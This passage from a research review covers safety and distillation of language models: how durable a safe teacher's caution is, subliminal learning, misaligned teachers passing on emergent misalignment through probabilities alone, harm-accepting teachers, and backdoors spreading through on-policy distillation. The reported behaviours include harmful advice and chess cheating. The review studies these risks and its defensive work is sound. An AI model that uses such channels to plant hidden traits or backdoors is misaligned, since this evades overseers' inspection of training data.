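| Llama 8B, ordinary safety training | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.1% |
| Llama 8B, on-policy with GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.5% |

Distillation from a small teacher with GOLD made the caution of much larger students more durable, and the students remained much more capable than the teacher. The student trained with ULD ended up less safe than with ordinary safety training.

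The benefit was smaller for the Llama models than for SmolLM2. Compared with ordinary safety training, on-policy distillation reduced the rise in attack success by 57% for SmolLM2, 46% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 29% for the larger Llama. On JailbreakBench, the larger Llama did worse with GOLD than with ordinary safety training (18% compared with 15%). Shang and colleagues did not train either Llama model on SafeLM's text, so these results do not compare on-policy and off-policy distillation.

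Other work suggests some of the loss comes from GOLD itself. Hugging Face used it to teach the Countdown number puzzle to three small students. The Qwen3 teacher scored 71%. A Qwen2.5 student with nearly the same vocabulary scored 65%, a Llama student with 64% overlap scored 42%, and a Gemma student with 6% overlap scored 3%. The students came from different families, so vocabulary may not fully explain the differences in their scores.

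GOLD can also harm the student when the most important tokens are unmatched. In *X-Token*, Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama student with a Qwen3 teacher on fixed text. Llama has single tokens for numbers such as "201", while Qwen3 writes them digit by digit, so all 1,100 of Llama's two- and three-digit number tokens were unmatched. GOLD paired these tokens with unrelated ones of similar rank, and training on the matched tokens pushed the number tokens' probabilities down further. The student scored 2.6% on GSM8K, compared with 10.3% after the same amount of training without a teacher. Linking tokens such as "201" to their separate digits raised the score to 15.5%. This problem probably affects refusals less, because they mostly use common words that both vocabularies are likely to contain.

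Researchers disagree about whether to use the stretches of text that the two models split into different tokens. *SimCT* (2026) turns each stretch into an extra item that both models can score. If one model splits "happy" into "hap" and "py" and the other into "ha", "pp" and "y", the method compares their scores for the whole word. This gave better results in mathematics and programming than training on shared tokens alone.

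Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*. In their three pairs of models, 86% to 97% of the student's tokens lined up one to one with the teacher's, and the researchers graded only those tokens. The table shows average scores in mathematics and programming for a Llama student with a Qwen2.5 teacher.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
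| Before distillation | 27.0% |
| GOLD | 27.2% |
| ULD | 29.1% |
| SimCT | 31.6% |
| Only tokens that line up one to one | 32.9% |

Grading only the aligned tokens also gave the best average on the other two pairs. When Hou and colleagues added a loss for the remaining text, accuracy fell at all 18 settings they tried. GOLD did better than ULD on the other two pairs, so its poor result here is not general. Still, a simpler method might have passed more of SafeLM's caution to the Llama students. Nobody in these studies tested that, since Hou and colleagues measured only mathematics and programming.

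GOLD's original code also had a bug that could affect Llama 3 students. Llama 3 puts a special token at the start of a text. If the teacher did not, the program could not find any point where the two texts matched, so it treated the whole answer as one group. Hugging Face fixed this in June 2026 by comparing positions in the original text.

### When the later training is harmful

Shang and colleagues also ran a harsher test of how long caution lasts than training on arithmetic alone. They replaced part of the GSM8K data with unsafe questions and answers, then measured attack success on 500 other unsafe questions, using a different classifier.

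| Share of harmful training data | Student with ordinary safety training | Student distilled on-policy from SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.4% | 21.4% |
| 10% | 57.4% | 51.0% |

With 20% or more harmful data, the two SmolLM2 students did about equally badly. SafeLM's rate was 23.2% with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%. Distillation therefore passed on some resistance to harmless training but much less of SafeLM's resistance to harmful training.

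SafeLM's resistance also has limits. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it for several passes on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which raised its attack success rate above 75%. It was also vulnerable to prefilling attacks. A student that copied SafeLM perfectly would probably have the same weaknesses.

Li and colleagues describe SafeLM as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model, which explains why Shang and colleagues used just one teacher. A different kind of safety pretraining might pass on more caution. Li and colleagues trained a model of the same size on text with a short safety judgement after every passage. After training on harmful data, its attack success rate was 79.5%, but the rate was 7.0% when they mixed a few of its original training examples into that data and prompted it to begin each answer with a safety judgement. Nobody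 has reported using this model as a teacher.

### Images and forgotten knowledge

Shang and colleagues also tried the method on a Qwen2.5 model that accepts images. SafeLM can't process images, so it graded only answers to text prompts. The distilled student and a student with ordinary safety training both had an attack success rate of 0% at first on harmful requests with images. After further training on harmless science questions, the rate rose to 8.8% for the distilled student and 33.3% for the other. The distilled student had also trained on general image tasks, which may have helped it keep its ability to read text in pictures.

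Shang and colleagues also tested whether a teacher could pass on a lack of knowledge instead of extra caution. The teacher's developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data, and the researchers used this teacher to make Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, forget that knowledge. They compared the result with a standard method of removing knowledge after training. They measured how often each model picked the right answer to questions about hazardous biology, so a lower score is better.

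| Model | Before arithmetic training | After arithmetic training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% |
| Zephyr, standard removal | 28.1% | 36.3% |
| Zephyr, on-policy distillation | 31.3% | 32.0% |

The distilled model forgot slightly less at first but recovered almost nothing afterwards. It also lost more general ability, averaging 51.4% compared with 56.9% for the standard method, and most of that difference came from its lower arithmetic score.

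## Unwanted traits passed on through the teacher's scores

SafeLM's scores made students of other sizes and families more cautious. A teacher with a harmful trait might pass it on in the same way, even if the training text shows no sign of it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

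### Owls in a list of numbers

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who prompted a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student on the remaining numbers. The student developed the same preference, even though it had no instruction about owls. Code and written reasoning also passed on traits, including misalignment, so a teacher that gave harmful or deceptive answers could make its student do the same.

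The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This suggests that the numbers contain traces that affect only closely related models.

Later work found many of these traces in divergence tokens, which are tokens that teachers with different traits would predict differently. For example, after "483, 127," a teacher that loves owls might be most likely to write 912, while a teacher that loves cats might be most likely to write 305. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a study in which such tokens were rare, but leaving them out of training removed most of the transfer.

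SafeSteer's teacher refused requests because its developers had added a fixed direction to its internal activations. Blank and colleagues found that instructing a teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding such a direction, and that the student learns a similar direction from the numbers the teacher writes. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote, the student picked up almost none of the preference. For four of the 16 animals they tested on a Qwen model, adding the direction did not produce the preference, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

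### Why the student's first step follows the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Take an output that has nothing to do with owls, such as the score for the number 912. Write g for the gradient of that output, which lists how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. To a first approximation,

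teacher's output − student's output = g · Δ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent with learning rate η, its first step is

student's step = η · (g · Δ) · g

(with a constant factor absorbed into η). The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

student's step · Δ = η · (g · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student's first step cannot go against the teacher's change. If that change affects the output at all, the step goes partly in the same direction.

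For example, suppose a model has two weights and only the first affects how strongly it favors owls. The teacher's change is (0.1, 0), and the gradient for the number 912 is (0.6, 0.8). The two models' scores for 912 then differ by 0.06. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student's step is (0.018, 0.024). The student trained only on a number, but its owl weight moved 18% of the way to the teacher's.

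The argument no longer applies if the student starts from different weights, because the difference in scores then mostly reflects everything else that separates the two models. It does not depend on whether the student or the teacher wrote the prefix, provided that training compares the two models' outputs there.

The argument covers only the first training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may stop following the teacher once the models have moved far from their shared start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. A student with the same starting weights was then trained on images of random noise to match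 only the teacher's three meaningless outputs.

The student still recognised 55% of real digits on average, when guessing would give 10%. On 78% of steps, its update had a tiny overlap with the direction that improves digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each update, the student matched the three outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of the digits. A very small bias can therefore add up over many steps, at least in a network this simple.

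### What probabilities add to the text

Dubiński and colleagues compared training on a teacher's text with training on its probabilities. The teacher had learned from 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a random mathematical function, a skill the student did not have. It then wrote lists of words and answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed all digits from this text.

A student that learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student that learned only from the written tokens explained none of it. The researchers also used the teacher's probabilities over number sequences to pass on a habit of cheating at chess. The student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

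A shared starting point may also matter less when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small models a preference for an animal and used them as teachers. With number sequences, a very slight preference passed even between models with different starting weights and training data. In the Pythia family, 97% of students that started from the same model as their teacher ended with a stronger preference than every comparison student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. For students that shared neither starting weights nor training data order with their teacher, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

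In their on-policy experiments, the student continued passages of general text, and the researchers discarded any that mentioned the animal. Training used reverse KL over the full vocabulary. A preference for bears now passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families. Students built from the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

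Much of this transfer has a simple explanation. Full-vocabulary scoring includes the teacher's higher probability for "bear" even when the word never appears in the text. Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison in a version that used forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens, and the transfer fell sharply. It almost disappeared with a 160-million-parameter Pythia teacher and a 410-million-parameter Pythia student. Filtering the training text therefore gives little protection if the teacher's probabilities still include the words the filter removed.

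### A misaligned teacher and harmless prompts

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-policy distillation passes on misalignment, a more complex trait than a fondness for bears. They made teachers by fine-tuning chat models on about 4,100 harmful answers of one kind. In one medical example, a user who feels better asks about giving up an antidepressant, and the model says to simply stop taking it. Training on one kind of bad answer often makes a model misbehave on other topics too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

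The student was a copy of the chat model from before the harmful training. It learned from the teacher on 240 prompts covering 29 topics, from cooking to law. The researchers compared fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, off-policy distillation on the same answers using forward KL over the teacher's full distribution, and on-policy distillation using sampled-token reverse KL.

Another model rated the teacher's answers for safety and coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored well on both. All three methods used the same prompts, number of answers and number of training steps.

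The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave coherent but misaligned answers. The first two columns are averages over four teachers trained on harmful advice or harmful critiques about medicine or sport. The last column covers a wider test and twelve teachers, some of them less misaligned.

| Model | Four teachers, general prompts | Four teachers, mathematics prompts | Twelve teachers, general prompts |
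|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% | 6.7% | – |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% | 83.3% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 57.6% | 25.6% | 29.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% | 41.2% |
| Off-policy, full distribution | 71.5% | 31.8% | 39.9% |

With the general prompts, the on-policy student became about ten times as likely as the original model to give a misaligned answer, without seeing any text the teacher had written. It also became more misaligned than the student fine-tuned on teacher text. The same was true of a Qwen and an OLMo model. But on-policy distillation did not clearly pass on more misalignment than off-policy distillation with the full distribution, which passed on slightly more with four teachers and slightly less with twelve.

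The two off-policy students read the same text, so the 14-point difference between them in the first column comes from the teacher's probabilities. On-policy distillation took longer to have its full effect, so a shorter experiment would have made it look safer than it was. In one set of runs with twelve teachers, its misalignment rate was 34.8% after one pass through the prompts and 42.2% after three. Off-policy distillation with the full distribution reached 40.2% after one pass.

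The general prompts were harmless, but many left room for a harmful answer. The researchers had chosen a third of them for that reason, including one in which a user has had enough of their husband and asks what to do. The teacher's scores on such answers are closely related to the trait, so mathematics problems are a stricter test. Training on these problems passed on much less misalignment, even with 7,500 answers instead of 1,200, and on-policy distillation lost its lead over fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues suggest that a mathematical solution offers fewer opportunities to express misalignment. All three students still became several times more misaligned than the original model.

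### Removing the student's harmful answers

On-policy training might pass on unwanted traits only because the student occasionally writes something harmful and the teacher rewards it. Askin and colleagues tested this by rating each student answer before the teacher's scores could affect training. They discarded every answer that fell below the safety and coherence standard, which left 80% to 85% of the answers.

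| Student | Misaligned answers, all rollouts | Misaligned answers, filtered rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.8% |

The filter made no real difference, probably because the teacher also penalises safe answers. Suppose the student has written "Before you stop taking it, you should" and gives "talk", as in "talk to your doctor", a probability of 0.6. If the misaligned teacher gives it 0.2, the reward for writing "talk" is ln(0.2 / 0.6), or about −1.1. The answer is safe and passes the filter, but training on it makes the student less likely to give that advice again.

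This may also explain why misalignment passed to the student during on-policy training but the habit of reasoning in Spanish did not. The student in the Spanish test almost never wrote Spanish, whereas a chat model can already answer a request for advice in many ways, some more careful than others. A small change in the probabilities of those answers can make the model much less careful.

### Swapping the teacher and the text

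When the same teacher writes the training text and supplies the probabilities, researchers can't tell which of the two passes on a trait. Askin and colleagues separated the two effects using off-policy distillation with the full distribution. One Qwen3-14B model had trained on harmful medical tutoring and another on harmful summaries about sport. Each model wrote answers to the general prompts, and each supplied the teacher probabilities for both sets. The table shows the students' misalignment rates on three kinds of request.

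| Teacher | Author of the text | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 76.0% | 26.5% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 20.8% | 19.5% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 22.2% | 24.5% |

The students' behaviour depended more on the teacher than on who wrote the text. Changing the author shifted the rates by at most five points, while changing the teacher shifted the rate for medical tutoring by more than 50 points.

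A misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment by scoring text that it didn't write and that has nothing wrong with it, so inspecting the text would not reveal the problem. In another test, the researchers used 2,000 mathematics problems with the reference solutions from the dataset. A student that matched the misaligned teacher's probabilities on those solutions gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher had written the solutions.

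Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears and that the training text affects how much of it passes to the student. Training on mathematics questions passed on less misalignment than training on general questions, whichever method the student used.

### An aligned teacher restores alignment

The same training can also reduce misalignment. Askin and colleagues took students that had become misaligned and trained them with the original, aligned chat model as the teacher. With the general prompts, all three kinds of training brought misalignment back close to its original level, and on-policy distillation had no special advantage.

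They also tried a much harder case, where the text was 800 of the harmful answers that had made the student misaligned. The aligned teacher gave its full distribution at every prefix of those answers.

| Student | Before realignment | After, general prompts | After, harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

This is encouraging for on-policy safety training, because a student that has begun to comply also gives its teacher harmful text as context. Even with that context, the aligned teacher's probabilities differed enough from the student's to make the student safe again. But these were short, single answers, so the result may not hold for long ones.

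Realignment was also more complete, restoring almost normal behaviour, whereas a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its trait. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. The student had behaved well shortly before realignment, as in Thinking Machines' repair of its company assistant, so the result gives little reason to expect the same for a student that had never been safe.

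### Passing on a willingness to accept harm

Askin and colleagues' students all started as copies of the model their teacher was trained from. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used students with different base models and trained them on ordinary science questions. The two teachers were versions of Qwen3-32B trained on 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed.

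Tang and Yen tested their models on ManagerBench, in which an AI agent must choose between achieving its business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%, and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. The two versions solved problems about equally well, and neither became significantly more willing to answer harmful requests.

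For off-policy training, each teacher wrote step-by-step solutions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct solutions to questions that every version could answer. They fine-tuned students on one teacher's solutions at a time. For on-policy training, the students answered the questions themselves, and a teacher scored the tokens they wrote. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, which uses nearly the same tokens as the teacher, and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Granite divides text differently, so the teacher scored matching stretches of text instead. The table shows how often each student avoided harm.

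| Student and training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher text | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 7.4 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher text | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on-policy | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% | 9.1 points |

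Both kinds of training passed on the difference between the teachers, even though the questions had nothing to do with safety. The gap was about three times as large with teacher text, which is the opposite of Askin and colleagues' ranking.

But the two methods were not compared under matched settings. Fine-tuning used a peak learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate for on-policy training, and updated the student after every 16 answers instead of every 64. Piskorz and colleagues had found that the learning rate largely determined how much a student changed outside its task, and a change in attitude to harm is one such side effect. The KL direction also differed, and Tang and Yen did not tune the on-policy settings.

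The table also compares teacher-text results from one random seed with on-policy results averaged over three. Two further runs with teacher text gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. Averaging all three runs lowers the gaps to 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Granite. These are still at least twice as large as the on-policy gaps, but the difference in learning rate could account for that.

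On-policy training passed on recklessness more clearly than caution. The Qwen2.5 student was no more cautious when trained with the harm-avoiding teacher than with the original one. For Granite, which of the two teachers produced the more cautious student depended on the seed. The harm-avoiding teacher was only about six points more cautious than the original, so it had little extra caution to pass on. Yet students fine-tuned on its text became 7 to 13 points more cautious than students fine-tuned on the original teacher's text.

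The trait was also fairly specific. Training on text written by the harm-accepting teacher did not consistently make students more willing to answer harmful requests, so a standard refusal test could have missed the change. Transfer was weaker when Tang and Yen used Mistral models as teachers, and one of the three students they tried showed almost none.

### Leaving out 2% of the tokens

Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens in the teacher-written solutions by giving both teachers the same prefix. They marked a position if the teacher that wrote the solution ranked the token in the text first and the other teacher ranked a different token first. About 2% of positions qualified. Most of the tokens there were ordinary words and symbols, such as "the" or "how", with no obvious connection to harm.

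They then fine-tuned new students without those positions. For comparison, they trained others without the same number of randomly chosen positions.

| Positions left out | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random positions | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the gap for both students without significantly affecting their accuracy. The evidence is stronger for Granite, whose gap fell well below the lowest of the three ordinary runs, while the Qwen2.5 gap of 19.6 points is within the range that different seeds had produced. The gap also persisted when other models paraphrased the solutions. Tang and Yen did not run either test on-policy, where a developer would have to identify the important positions in each new answer the student writes.

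Later safety training helped but did not remove the teacher's influence. Tang and Yen trained students on pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related requests. The Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher improved its harm avoidance from 31.0% to 39.3%, while the student of the original teacher reached 52.1% after the same training.

### What each comparison held fixed

The studies disagree about whether on-policy training passes on an unwanted trait more strongly than training on text written by the teacher. They also changed different things at the same time.

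| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Askin and colleagues: on-policy and fine-tuning | Teacher, starting model, prompts, number of answers and training steps | Author of the text, KL direction, filtering of the text |
| Askin and colleagues: on-policy and off-policy with the full distribution | The same | The same, and how much of the teacher's distribution the student saw |
| Tang and Yen: on-policy and fine-tuning | Teachers, students and source of the questions | Author of the text, KL direction, filtering of the text, learning rate and batch size |

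Askin and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, and its main result held for three model families. But it doesn't show that student-written text is why on-policy distillation beat fine-tuning. A further test came closer to isolating the effect of who wrote the text. They had the original student answer the general prompts once, saved the answers, and used them for off-policy distillation with forward KL and the full distribution. The misaligned teacher passed on about as much misalignment through the student's text as through text it wrote itself.

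That agrees with Piskorz and colleagues, who found that who wrote the text mattered little under forward KL but much more under reverse KL. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for reverse KL. The teacher had a hidden behaviour that it showed only under a particular condition, and on-policy distillation passed this behaviour on more strongly than any of three off-policy methods, including one that also used reverse KL.
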